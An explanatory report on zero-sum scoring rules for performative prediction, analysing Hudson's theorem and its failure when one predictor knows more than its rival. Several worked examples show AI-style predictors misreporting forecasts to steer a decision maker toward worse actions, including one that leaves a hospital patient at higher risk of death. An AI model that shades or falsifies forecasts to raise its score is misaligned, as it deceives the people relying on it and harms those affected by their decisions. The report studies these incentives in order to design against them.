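# Unequal predictors in zero-sum forecasting: does honesty survive when one knows more?

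## Why score two predictors against each other?

In zero-sum forecasting, two predictors, human or machine, forecast the same event, and each receives its own accuracy score minus its rival's, so one gains what the other loses. The method comes from the study of scoring rules, which goes back to work on weather forecasts around 1950. It addresses a problem that arises when acting on a forecast can change the event being predicted. A weather forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, but a hospital or a bank that acts on a forecast can affect the outcome.

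A predictor scored on real events can raise its score by choosing a forecast for its effect on the people who read it. Rubi Hudson, a researcher at the University of Toronto, proved that zero-sum scoring removes this advantage if both predictors know the same things about the world. The proof does not cover cases where one predictor knows more.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A performative prediction changes the probability of the outcome it predicts. The name comes from a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of credit scoring, in which customers rearrange their finances to suit the model and the model stops working. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses the hypothetical example of a newspaper whose AI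 forecasts bank runs. Readers see the forecast, then decide whether to withdraw their money.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to any patient whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A report of 90% triggers extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%, while a report of 20% leaves the risk at 90%. No report stays correct once the hospital has acted on it. The best-scoring report is exactly 70%, the highest figure that does not trigger extra care, and it leaves the patient with a 90% chance of dying.

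Hudson lists several ways a predictor could come to behave like this by accident. A model may search over possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. Developers may keep only the models that score well, which favours any model whose forecasts happen to make events easier to predict. A model trained only on historical records may learn to aim for a good score and keep that aim once its forecasts influence events.

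The worry matters most for proposals to make powerful AI safe by confining it to answering questions. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that a system trained by scoring its answers against what actually happens can in principle pick whichever self-fulfilling answer gives it the lowest loss. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training on a fixed body of data instead, so that the effects of a published prediction never feed back as reward. Zero-sum scoring leaves that feedback in place but changes the reward the predictor can get from it.

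### What an ordinary scoring rule rewards

A strictly proper scoring rule scores probability forecasts so that reporting one's true belief gives a higher expected score than any other report, provided the report cannot affect the outcome. A standard example is the quadratic score, −(p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The best possible score is 0, and a forecast of 0.8 earns −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it does not.

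If the true probability is q, the expected score is

−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the score in the same way. The term (p − q)² is the predictor's error, which an honest and well-informed predictor brings to zero. The term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is, and it adds to the predictor's penalty however good the forecast is. It is 0.25 for an event with a probability of 0.5, 0.16 for a probability of 0.2, and about 0.01 for a probability of 0.01.

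As long as the forecast doesn't influence the event, the uncertainty term subtracts a fixed amount from the score, and the predictor can ignore it. Once the forecast has influence, that amount depends on the report, and a predictor can raise its score by making the event more certain. According to Hudson, all strictly proper scoring rules, not just the quadratic score, give higher expected scores when the true probabilities are more extreme. He repeats the grim illustration that "a dead human is more predictable than a live one."

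For the intensive-care example, the formula gives the results described. A report of 0.70 brings no extra care, so the true risk is 0.9 and the expected score is −0.04 − 0.09 = −0.13. A report just above 0.70 brings extra care, which makes the true risk 0.2 and the expected score about −0.25 − 0.16 = −0.41. A report of 0.20 brings no extra care, so the true risk is again 0.9, and the expected score is the lowest of the three at −0.49 − 0.09 = −0.58.

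Switching to a different strictly proper scoring rule does not fix this. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for every such rule, there are situations in which exactly one forecast would be accurate once published, but some inaccurate forecast scores higher. They also find that, under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate. In their simulations with the quadratic score, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

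### Asking about each action separately

A forecast usually influences events because somebody reacts to it. That suggests asking for a conditional prediction, which forecasts what will happen if a given action is taken. The hospital would ask for the risk of death with extra care and, separately, the risk without it. The answers are 20% and 90%, and publishing them does not change them. Boeken and colleagues give the example of climate projections, which predict future temperatures under several scenarios of air pollution. They also prove that the method is sound if the forecast affects the outcome only through the thing it is conditional on.

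The actions therefore have to be described in enough detail to keep the predictor from influencing the outcome of each one. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks how much they would enjoy lunch at each of several restaurants, without saying what they would order. By forecasting a disappointing meal, the predictor can push the diner towards a cheap dish, and so influence how much they enjoy the lunch.

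Even with a perfect list of actions, a flaw remains. The hospital can treat a patient in only one way, so it observes only one of the two outcomes and can't score the other forecast. Suppose the honest forecasts are 0.90 without extra care and 0.20 with it. If the predictor reports both honestly, the hospital gives the care and the predictor's expected score is −0.16. If the predictor instead reports 0.95 with extra care, the care looks useless and the hospital withholds it. The predictor's expected score rises to −0.09, because only its accurate forecast of 0.90 is scored.

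The same thing happens in a simpler example. A decision maker wants a project to succeed and can take action A, which succeeds with probability 0.5, or action B, which succeeds with probability 0.2. A single predictor knows both probabilities and earns the quadratic score on whichever action the decision maker takes.

| Report for A | Report for B | Action taken | Predictor's expected score | Chance of success |
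|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | A | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | B | −0.16 | 0.2 |

The predictor gains 0.09 by running down the better action, and the decision maker loses three-fifths of the chance of success.

The example is a variant of one in Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). The original gives action B a probability of 0.25 and uses the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. Boeken and colleagues redid the original with the quadratic score and found that honesty scores −0.25 and the false report scores about −0.19.

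Othman and Sandholm then proved that no symmetric score repairs the problem for a single predictor if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. A score is symmetric if swapping the labels "success" and "failure" doesn't change it. The argument is short when outcomes are yes/no and the score depends only on the forecast for the action taken. For any strictly proper rule, an honest predictor's expected score is a curve that bends upwards as a function of q, the action's chance of success. Symmetry makes the curve the same at q and 1 − q, so its lowest point is at q = 0.5. If the best available action has an even chance of success and the alternative is worse, the predictor expects a higher score from the worse action and so has an incentive to mislead the decision maker into taking it.

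The decision maker could give up symmetry and reward the predictor according to how good the outcome is, but would then have to assign a number to the value of every possible outcome. Hudson regards this as one of the hard parts of AI alignment and wants to avoid it. The decision maker could also keep the symmetric score and choose at random, giving every action some chance of being taken so that any forecast might be tested. That means occasionally taking very bad actions, and few people could commit to it.

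### Subtracting the rival's score

The way out that Hudson found is to ask two predictors and to score each of them relative to the other. The zero-sum score is a predictor's own score minus its rival's score on the same outcome. Write p and w for the two reports on the action taken. With the quadratic score, the predictor that reports p can expect

[−(p − q)² − q(1 − q)] − [−(w − q)² − q(1 − q)] = (w − q)² − (p − q)².

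Both predictors' scores contain the same uncertainty term because they forecast the same event, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it and leaves only the two errors. In the example with actions A and B, two honest predictors each expect zero whichever action the decision maker takes, so neither has a reason to prefer the easier action. They also have no reason to make the world harder to predict, since that would hurt both equally. With more than two predictors, each one receives its own score minus the average of the others', and the uncertainty term still cancels.

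The decision maker now has two forecasts for every action and needs a rule for combining them. Under the optimistic rule, the decision maker judges each action by its more favourable forecast. If one predictor gives an action a 0.3 chance of success and the other gives it 0.6, it counts as 0.6. Under the averaging rule, the decision maker uses the mean of the two forecasts, which is 0.45 in this case. Under either rule, the decision maker then takes the action with the highest resulting value.

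The original papers use different names from this report. In the preprint *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) calls the optimistic rule "optimistic-max" and the score "zero-sum". The version published at the AAAI conference in 2025 uses "ISA-max" for the optimistic rule, where ISA stands for "independent from suboptimal alternatives", and "LSS" for the score, short for "linearly zero-sum, strictly proper, and symmetric". Both versions use "mean-max" for the averaging rule.

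### Hudson's theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes two or more predictors who all know the true probability of every outcome under every action. They receive the zero-sum score, and the decision maker follows the optimistic rule. An equilibrium is a set of reports from which no predictor could raise its expected score by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the truly best action, and every predictor reports honestly about that action. Honest reports about every action are always an equilibrium. A predictor gains nothing by misreporting actions the decision maker does not take, though it may not lose anything either.

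The proof considers one predictor and holds its rival's report fixed. For any particular action, the predictor then cannot change its rival's score. Subtracting a fixed number from a strictly proper score leaves it strictly proper, so the predictor's best report about that action is the honest one. The remaining step is to show that no predictor gains by changing which action the decision maker takes.

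Hudson uses the lemma that every predictor's expected score is exactly zero in any equilibrium. We can check this directly for two predictors and the quadratic score. A predictor that reports the truth about every action has no error, so its expected score is (w − q)², which is at least zero whatever the decision maker does. Either predictor can therefore guarantee itself an expected score of at least zero, and since the two scores add up to zero, neither can expect more than zero in equilibrium.

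In equilibrium, no forecast can make an action look better than the best action really is. If one did, then under the optimistic rule the decision maker would take an action because of an inflated forecast. The other predictor could report the truth about that action without changing the decision, because only the most favourable forecast counts. It would score the square of the inflated forecast's error, which is more than zero, and by the lemma that can't happen in equilibrium. For example, suppose one predictor gives action B a 0.6 chance when the true chance is 0.2, and the decision maker takes B. A rival that reports 0.2 gains 0.16, and the first predictor loses the same amount.

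Understating the best action's chance fails for a similar reason. Suppose a predictor gives A a 0.1 chance when the truth is 0.5, a lie that worked when it was the only predictor. Its rival can report 0.5. The optimistic rule then uses 0.5 for A, and the decision maker takes A because nothing else looks better. The rival again gains 0.16 and the liar loses the same amount. If both predictors report 0.1, the decision maker takes B and each scores zero. This is not an equilibrium, because either predictor could gain 0.16 from the other by reporting the truth about A, which would lead the decision maker to take A again.

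Predictors can get away with false forecasts for actions that aren't taken, within limits. Suppose both predictors report honestly about A, and the truth about B is 0.2. A predictor can safely report zero for B, because its rival could exploit the error only by getting B chosen. That would take a forecast above 0.5, which is further from the truth than zero is. Forecasts for B must be more accurate when B is nearly as good as A. If the truth about B were 0.45, the rival could get B chosen with a forecast just over 0.5, an error of only about 0.05, so it would profit from any report on B below 0.40. In equilibrium, the decision maker therefore learns a good deal about actions that are nearly as good as the chosen one, and may learn almost nothing about those that are much worse.

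Hudson admits that the optimistic rule is hard to follow, because a decision maker who receives two conflicting forecasts may not want to ignore one of them. He proves a version of the theorem for the averaging rule, but only for two predictors. It requires a weak condition on the decision maker's preferences, which anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies. With three predictors, a single honest one can be unable to shift the averages enough to change the decision. Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.55, and all three predictors report zero for A and 0.55 for B. The decision maker takes B, and everyone scores zero. The most one predictor can do to favour A is report 1 for A and zero for B, which brings the averages to about 0.33 for A and 0.37 for B. The decision maker still takes B, so the bad outcome is an equilibrium. With two predictors, one of them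 can report 0.6 for A and zero for B, which gives averages of 0.30 and 0.275. The decision maker then takes A, and the predictor who changed its report scores 0.36.

Hudson also proves a converse. Among symmetric scores, only zero-sum ones can give this kind of guarantee whatever the decision maker's preferences. If zero-sum scoring fails in some setting, no other symmetric score can replace it.

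### Where equal knowledge comes in

The proof's lemma assumes that the predictors have equal knowledge. Both must be able to secure a score of at least zero on every action, which requires reporting the true probability of every outcome. A predictor with poorer evidence can report its honest belief and still expect to lose to a better-informed rival. Its loss is the square of its error. Since the error will differ from one action to another, so will the rival's gain, which gives the rival a reason to care what the decision maker does. The steps against overstatement and understatement also assume equal knowledge. In both, a predictor punishes a lie by reporting the truth, and one that does not know the truth may fail to notice the lie.

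By contrast, the uncertainty term cancels without any such assumption, because both predictors forecast the same event, whatever either believes about it.

Hudson explicitly makes the assumption "for now" and leaves removing it to later work. He thinks it is less of a concern when both predictors are part of the same AI model. The 2024 preprint says much the same. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 1 December 2026), which builds on the theorem, still describes it as a result about two agents "with the same beliefs".

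## What does the better predictor earn when its rival is wrong?

The stronger predictor's expected zero-sum score is its rival's squared error minus its own. If it knows the true probability q and reports it, its own error is zero, and only the error in the rival's report w is left:

score gap = (w − q)².

The stronger predictor therefore gains most if the decision maker takes the action that its rival misjudges most.

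Suppose the decision maker wants a project to succeed and can take one of three actions, A, B or C. The stronger predictor knows each action's true chance of success, and the weaker one is right only about B.

| Action | True chance of success | Weaker predictor's forecast | Honest lone predictor's expected score | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.25 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.16 | 0 |
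| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.24 | 0.09 |

The decision maker should take A. A lone predictor would prefer B, because its outcome is the easiest to predict. The stronger of two predictors would prefer C, because its rival is far too pessimistic about C. Zero-sum scoring still makes predictability irrelevant, but the rival's errors now matter. Whether the stronger predictor can get C chosen depends on how the decision maker combines the forecasts, which the next section examines.

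The preference is not always harmful. If the weaker predictor gave A a chance of 0.1, the gap on A would be 0.16, and the stronger predictor would want the same action as the decision maker. The gap also doesn't depend on the direction of the error. A forecast of 0.7 for C would give a gap of 0.09, just as a forecast of 0.1 does.

Hudson and his co-authors illustrated the problem in 2023 with film recommendations. Two predictors forecast how a user will rate each film if they watch it. One draws on many facts about the user and the film. The other makes similar forecasts for most films but always predicts a rating of zero for *Pulp Fiction*. The first predictor can beat its rival only if the user watches *Pulp Fiction*, so it gains by getting them to watch it. In a yes/no version, suppose the user has a 0.6 chance of enjoying *Pulp Fiction* and a 0.9 chance of enjoying another film. Both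 predictors give the correct probability for the other film, but the weaker one predicts that the user has no chance of enjoying *Pulp Fiction*. The gap in expected score is 0.36 on *Pulp Fiction* and zero on the film the user would probably prefer.

The same incentive appears in decision markets, where the existing forecast takes the place of the weaker rival. Experts take turns revising a public forecast for each action, and each earns the difference between its own forecast's score and the previous one's. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance, while an expert believes the chances are 70% and 80%. With the quadratic score, the expert expects to earn 0.01 if the manager hires A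 and nothing if the manager hires B, because the market is already right about B. The expert therefore gains by pushing B's figure below 70%, so that the manager hires A, the worse developer.

Relative scoring existed before anyone applied it to this problem. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012) describes a scheme by Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) that scores each forecast by its quality relative to the others, with the scores summing to zero. In an ordinary forecasting contest, the gap between scores rewards skill, but it causes trouble when the forecasts also influence which action someone takes.

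### The gap under other scoring rules

Every proper scoring rule has an associated divergence, which measures how much expected score a forecaster loses by reporting something other than the truth. For the quadratic score, it is the squared error used so far, as *How to show a probabilistic model is better* (2015) also shows. For the logarithmic score, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). With yes/no outcomes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the weaker predictor's report from the truth is

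q log(q/w) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − w)).

It is zero if w equals q and positive otherwise. Taking the logarithms to base 2 gives the answer in bits.

If the stronger predictor reports the truth, the score gap is the divergence of its rival's report from the truth. *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (2014) gives a similar result for a market that uses the logarithmic score, where a trader's expected profit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trader's belief and the market's.

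The scoring rule can change which action the stronger predictor prefers. Suppose one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and the rival reports 0.4, while another succeeds with probability 0.02 and the rival reports 0.10. Under the quadratic score the gaps are 0.01 and 0.0064, so the stronger predictor prefers the first action. Under the logarithmic score they are about 0.03 and 0.07 bits, so it prefers the second, because this score penalises errors about very unlikely events more heavily. As Hudson points out, assigning zero probability to a possible event gives an expected score of minus infinity under the logarithmic rule but only a limited loss under the quadratic one. In the yes/no version of the film example, the logarithmic gap on *Pulp Fiction* would be infinite.

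No strictly proper rule completely removes the incentive. Each penalises every error, so the stronger predictor gains something wherever its rival is wrong.

### A rival that knows nothing

Hudson considers the extreme case of a rival that knows nothing and gives every outcome of every action the same probability. With yes/no outcomes, it always reports 0.5. Its quadratic score is then −0.25 whatever happens, and subtracting that score simply adds 0.25 to the stronger predictor's own. The gap is

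(q − 0.5)² = 0.25 − q(1 − q).

An honest lone predictor expects a score of −q(1 − q), so the gap is the lone predictor's score plus a constant. The stronger predictor therefore ranks actions as it would without a rival, and its preference for predictable outcomes returns at full strength. In the previous section's example, A succeeded with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.2. The gap is zero on A and 0.09 on B, and this difference equals what the lone predictor gained by making the better action look worse.

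A more realistic rival might know how often actions succeed in general but not which ones are more likely to succeed. If one project in ten succeeds, the rival reports 0.1 for every project, and the gap is (q − 0.1)². This is 0.01 for a project sure to fail and 0.81 for one sure to succeed, so the stronger predictor gains most from the best projects, as the decision maker does.

The reverse is true if nine projects in ten succeed and the rival reports 0.9 for all of them. The gap is then 0.01 for a project that is sure to succeed and 0.81 for one that is sure to fail. When most actions turn out well and the weaker predictor can't tell which ones won't, the stronger predictor gains most on the actions that fail.

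### How much extra evidence is worth

A rival's forecast can also differ from the stronger predictor's because the rival lacks some evidence, even if it reasons perfectly. Suppose both predictors are honest Bayesians with a shared prior, so they start from the same probabilities and update them correctly. The stronger one has all the weaker one's evidence and more.

Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that a predictor with extra evidence has at least as good an expected score as its rival under every strictly proper rule. The two expected scores are equal only if the extra evidence adds no information about the outcome. So a weaker predictor that knows its rival has extra evidence should expect to lose on any action for which that evidence is relevant.

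Under the logarithmic score, the expected loss is the mutual information between the better predictor's extra evidence and the outcome, which is the average amount by which learning that evidence reduces uncertainty about the outcome. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) equates mutual information with the benefit of having the evidence when the logarithmic score measures accuracy. If the predictors also share some evidence, the benefit is the conditional mutual information, which is the average reduction in the uncertainty that remains after taking the shared evidence into account.

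For any particular piece of extra evidence, the score gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the forecasts made with and without it. Averaging this divergence over all the values the evidence might take gives the conditional mutual information. *Prediction Markets as Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) states this identity in general form.

Suppose the shared evidence gives an action an even chance of success, and the stronger predictor also sees the result of a test. Half the time the result is good and the chance of success rises to 0.8. Otherwise it falls to 0.2. The weaker predictor reports 0.5 in both cases. An even chance has one bit of uncertainty, while a chance of 0.8 or 0.2 has about 0.72 bits. The difference, 0.28 bits, is the mutual information and the stronger predictor's average gain if the decision maker takes the action. If the test has no bearing on a second action,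 the average gain on that action is zero. The stronger predictor then prefers the action the test is about, whatever the result.

With the quadratic score, the gap in this example is 0.09 for either result. In general, the average quadratic gap is the variance of the stronger predictor's forecast around the weaker one's. Jiao and colleagues show that with three or more outcomes, mutual information is the only measure of the benefit that meets a basic consistency condition. With yes/no outcomes, other measures also meet it, including the one based on the quadratic score. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, construct a measure of this kind from any proper scoring rule and prove that adding noise to the evidence never increases it. A predictor that saw only a noisy version of the test result would therefore have at most the same average advantage.

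Nine in ten of the projects discussed earlier succeed. If the stronger predictor can see for certain which ones will fail, its average quadratic gap is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, the same as in the test example. But the gap is 0.01 for a project that will succeed and 0.81 for one that will fail, and the stronger predictor knows which kind it is looking at when it makes its report. It therefore has the strongest reason to want a project to go ahead when it has just learned that the project will fail.

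### What the weaker predictor prefers

The weaker predictor's expected score is −(w − q)², so its preferences are the reverse of its rival's. It scores highest on actions it understands as well as its rival does. The stronger predictor ranks the three actions in the table C, A, B, and the weaker one ranks them B, A, C.

The weaker predictor has no stake in whether the action succeeds. Its preferences can protect the decision maker only by opposing the stronger predictor's.

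Hudson and his co-authors note that the two predictors' efforts might not cancel out if one is more capable or the decision rule favours it. The weaker predictor also has to know which actions to avoid, and that depends on why it is weaker.

### Wrong models, private evidence and self-knowledge

The weaker predictor may be wrong because of a fixed modelling error. Both predictors have the same evidence, but the weaker one misreads it, like the predictor that gives every user's rating of *Pulp Fiction* as zero. It repeats the error whenever the same question comes up, so the stronger predictor can learn from past forecasts where to expect it. The resulting gap can also be very large, because a predictor that is certain of the wrong answer loses 1, the maximum under the quadratic score. An honest Bayesian that only lacks some of the other predictor's evidence loses at most 0.25 on average.

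Another possible cause is a private signal, which is evidence that only one predictor has seen. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) notes that forecasters commonly have different evidence in practice and that organisers of forecasting contests often encourage this. Neither predictor then has to be stronger overall. If one has seen a confidential report on action A and the other has seen one on action B, each expects to win on the action it has studied and wants the decision maker to take it.

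Both predictors may also have private evidence about the same action. If they share a prior and report honestly, the average difference between their quadratic scores is the variance of one forecast minus the variance of the other. Suppose both start from 0.5, and one predictor's evidence moves its forecast to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance, while the other's evidence moves its forecast only to 0.6 or 0.4. The variances are 0.09 and 0.01, so the first predictor gains 0.08 on average. It can still lose on a particular occasion if its signal misleads it. The decision maker's choice of action can also reveal something about what the other predictor saw, a complication that a later section discusses.

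The weaker predictor may or may not know that it is weaker, whether the cause is a bad model or missing evidence. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) analyses forecasters with immutable beliefs, who keep their own estimates whatever others think, but notes that zero-sum payoffs discourage Bayesian forecasters from taking part. A Bayesian treats a rival's willingness to bet as evidence that the rival knows something. A Bayesian that can't withdraw still has a reason to favour actions on which its rival has little advantage.

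A forecaster with immutable beliefs sees no such danger. Suppose it gives an action a 0.6 chance of success, its rival gives it 0.3, and each can guess the other's report. The first forecaster expects to gain (0.3 − 0.6)² = 0.09 if the decision maker takes the action, and its rival also expects to gain 0.09. Their scores add up to zero, so they can't both be right, but each wants the decision maker to take the action on which they disagree most. The weaker predictor then has no reason to stop the stronger one from steering the decision maker toward that action, and may even help.

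## When can the better predictor steer the decision?

In the example with three actions, the stronger predictor scores highest if the decision maker takes C, although A is the better action. The weaker predictor gives A a 0.4 chance of success, so under the optimistic rule the stronger one can get C chosen by reporting less than 0.4 for A, say 0.3, and slightly more than 0.4 for C. The decision maker then takes C because it has the most favourable forecast. The stronger predictor's expected score is almost 0.09, instead of the 0.01 it would get by reporting honestly. The project's chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

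Steering sometimes requires a larger sacrifice than this, and sometimes it isn't worthwhile. The calculations below assume that the weaker predictor reports its honest beliefs and doesn't change them (a later section considers rivals who learn from each other's evidence), and that the stronger predictor knows the true probabilities and its rival's forecasts. From here on there are two actions, and B is always the better one.

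### What steering costs under the optimistic rule

The stronger predictor can try to get A chosen by understating B or overstating A. The optimistic rule limits the effect of understating B, because B never counts for less than the weaker predictor's forecast for it. A can be chosen only if at least one predictor gives it a higher forecast than that, so if the weaker predictor doesn't, the stronger one must.

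Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.80, and the weaker predictor reports 0.30 for A and 0.70 for B. If the stronger predictor is honest, the decision maker chooses B, and the stronger predictor's expected score is (0.70 − 0.80)² = 0.01. If the stronger predictor instead reports 0.70 for B and stays honest about A, then B counts as 0.70 and A as 0.75, so the decision maker chooses A. The stronger predictor's expected score is then (0.30 − 0.75)² = 0.2025, about twenty times as much.

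The lie doesn't lower the better predictor's score, because nobody scores the forecast for B. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) describes the same loophole in markets, where bets on a rejected option become void. But the lie works here only because A's true chance is above the weaker predictor's forecast for B. The decision maker's loss, which is 0.05 here, therefore can't exceed the weaker predictor's error on B, which is 0.10.

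If the weaker predictor is right about B, the stronger one gains nothing by understating B. Suppose the true chances are 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, and the weaker predictor reports 0.05 and 0.8. The decision maker will treat B as at least 0.8 whatever the stronger predictor reports, so the stronger predictor can get A taken only by reporting just over 0.8 for A. Its error of about 0.3 then brings a penalty of 0.09, while its rival's error of 0.45 brings one of 0.2025. The stronger predictor finishes about 0.11 ahead, compared with zero if it had reported honestly. The decision maker loses 0.3 by taking A instead of B.

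The stronger predictor's penalty of 0.09 is the square of the decision maker's loss. This is true whenever the weaker predictor is right about the best action and doesn't overrate the other one. The stronger predictor then has to raise its forecast for the worse action to the best action's true chance, and the quadratic score penalizes it by the square of that increase. It therefore gains from steering only if the weaker predictor's error on the worse action is larger than the decision maker's loss. The film example meets this condition, because the stronger predictor loses 0.09 by reporting just over 0.9 for *Pulp Fiction* but gains 0.36.

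The weaker predictor can also cause the damage alone. Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, and the weaker predictor reports 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B. The optimistic rule values A at 0.9 even when the stronger predictor honestly reports 0.2. The decision maker therefore chooses A, which lowers the probability of success by 0.6, and the stronger predictor gains 0.49. The stronger predictor could shift the decision to B by reporting just over 0.9 for it, but it would then lose about 0.01 instead of gaining 0.49, because the weaker predictor is right about B.

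The weaker predictor doesn't know that it is overrating A, so it won't correct itself. But the decision maker takes A and sees how it turns out, so repeated failures can expose the error. When the stronger predictor steers the decision maker away from a good action, the decision maker never sees how that action would have turned out.

Steering can even help the decision maker when the weaker predictor badly underrates the best action. Suppose the true chances are 0.7 for A and 0.8 for B, and the weaker predictor reports 0.85 for A and 0.3 for B. If the stronger predictor is honest, the decision maker takes A, which has the highest forecast, and the stronger predictor scores 0.0225. If it instead reports just over 0.85 for B, the decision maker takes B, the better action. The stronger predictor then loses about 0.0025 for exaggerating but gains 0.25 from its rival's error, so it also benefits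 from lying.

### A limit on the decision maker's loss

Under the optimistic rule and the quadratic score, the size of the weaker predictor's errors limits the harm. Let e(A) and e(B) be the sizes of its errors on actions A and B, and suppose the decision maker takes A although B is better.

The stronger predictor can secure an expected score of at least zero by being honest about everything, so it will not accept a negative one. Its own error on A therefore can't be larger than its rival's. This means that neither forecast for A is above q(A) + e(A), where q(A) is A's true chance. B counts for at least the weaker predictor's forecast, which is no lower than q(B) − e(B). Since the decision maker took A, A must have counted for at least as much as B:

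q(A) + e(A) ≥ q(B) − e(B).

Rearranging gives

q(B) − q(A) ≤ e(A) + e(B).

The decision maker's loss is therefore at most the sum of the weaker predictor's errors on the action taken and on the best action. This limit holds for any number of actions, and errors on the other actions don't affect it. In the three examples above where the decision maker lost 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6, the limits were 0.55, 0.45 and 0.7, respectively.

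The logarithmic score doesn't give the same protection. Suppose the weaker predictor gives A one chance in 10,000 when the truth is 2%, and correctly gives B a 13% chance, so its errors add up to just under 0.02. Under the logarithmic score, the stronger predictor can report slightly more than 13% for A and still expect to finish about 0.01 bits ahead, because this score heavily penalizes the weaker predictor for calling A almost impossible. The decision maker loses 0.11, more than five times the sum of the errors. Under the quadratic score, the same exaggeration would lower the stronger predictor's expected score by about 0.012, and the weaker predictor's error would offset only 0.0004 of that.

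### Why averaging is easier to steer

Under the averaging rule, a small error by the weaker predictor can lead to a large loss for the decision maker. Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.9. The weaker predictor is right about B but reports 0.45 for A, an error of 0.05. If the stronger predictor is honest, the averages are 0.475 for A and 0.9 for B, and the decision maker takes B. If the stronger predictor reports zero for B, B's average falls to 0.45, and the decision maker takes A. The stronger predictor then scores 0.0025 instead of zero, and the decision maker's chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

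Under the optimistic rule, the same lie would fail because B would still count as 0.9. To get A taken, the lying predictor would have to report more than 0.9 for A, losing 0.16 to gain 0.0025.

Hudson points out that under either rule, adding a little noise to one predictor's forecasts still leads to a nearly optimal choice for reasonable preferences. This holds in the example as long as the stronger predictor is honest, because an error of 0.05 on A is far too small to change the decision. The loss of 0.4 comes from the stronger predictor's response to the error.

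The averaging rule is vulnerable because one predictor can halve an action's value by reporting zero for it. If the weaker predictor's errors are tiny, the stronger one can get the decision maker to take any action that is more than about half as likely to succeed as the best one. Making the errors smaller doesn't remove the danger. Suppose B is certain to succeed, A has a 0.51 chance, and the weaker predictor's only error is to report 0.50 for A. If the stronger predictor reports zero for B, the decision maker chooses A, and the chance of success falls by 0.49. The stronger predictor still gains from this, though only by 0.0001.

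Giving more weight to the predictor with the better record makes steering easier for that predictor if the rival's reports are fixed. Suppose the stronger predictor's forecasts count for 90% of the average. The true chances are 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, and the weaker predictor reports 0.05 and 0.9. If the stronger predictor reports zero for B and is honest about A, the weighted averages are 0.095 for A and 0.09 for B. The decision maker then takes A, whose true chance is 0.8 lower than B's.

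Garrabrant (2017) describes an extreme version in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. A logical inductor is an algorithm that forms its beliefs by running a market among trading programs. In the example, an agent uses the market's prices to choose between a reward of 5 and a reward of 10. One trader holds most of the wealth, and the others are too poor to correct its prices. It prices the 5 accurately but the 10 as almost worthless. The agent takes the 5, so the trader never loses money on the false price and can do the same in the next round.

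### The rival can make the lie expensive

In the averaging example, a rival that expects the lie can punish it. Suppose the stronger predictor reports zero for B, and the weaker one raises its own report for B from 0.9 to 1. The average for B is then 0.5, which is higher than A's 0.475, so the decision maker takes B. The stronger predictor's error is 0.9 and its rival's is 0.1, so the stronger predictor's expected score is 0.01 − 0.81 = −0.80. If the rival had kept its report at 0.9, the lie would have gained the stronger predictor only 0.0025.

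Hudson's proof for the averaging rule depends on this kind of counter-move. The weaker predictor can make this move without knowing that it is wrong about A, because it only has to expect a lie about B, where its belief is correct.

But the threat doesn't make honest reporting an equilibrium in this example. If the weaker predictor reports 1 for B, the stronger one does best by reporting honestly, which earns it 0.01. The weaker predictor then does better by returning to 0.9, and once it does, the stronger predictor can profit from reporting zero again. The lack of an honest equilibrium doesn't by itself show how two strategic predictors would behave, or how often the decision maker would end up with A.

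### The two rules compared

The table shows the outcome under each rule when the stronger predictor replies as well as it can to a rival whose reports are fixed. In each pair, the first number is for A and the second is for B. "Score" is the stronger predictor's expected score, and "loss" is how far the chance of success falls below B's.

| True chances | Weaker predictor's reports | Optimistic rule | Averaging rule |
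|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.80 | 0.30, 0.70 | A; score 0.2025; loss 0.05 | A; score 0.2025; loss 0.05 |
| 0.50, 0.80 | 0.05, 0.80 | A; score 0.1125; loss 0.30 | A; score 0.14; loss 0.30 |
| 0.20, 0.80 | 0.90, 0.80 | A; score 0.49; loss 0.60 | A; score 0.49; loss 0.60 |
| 0.70, 0.80 | 0.85, 0.30 | B; score 0.2475; no loss | B; score 0.25; no loss |
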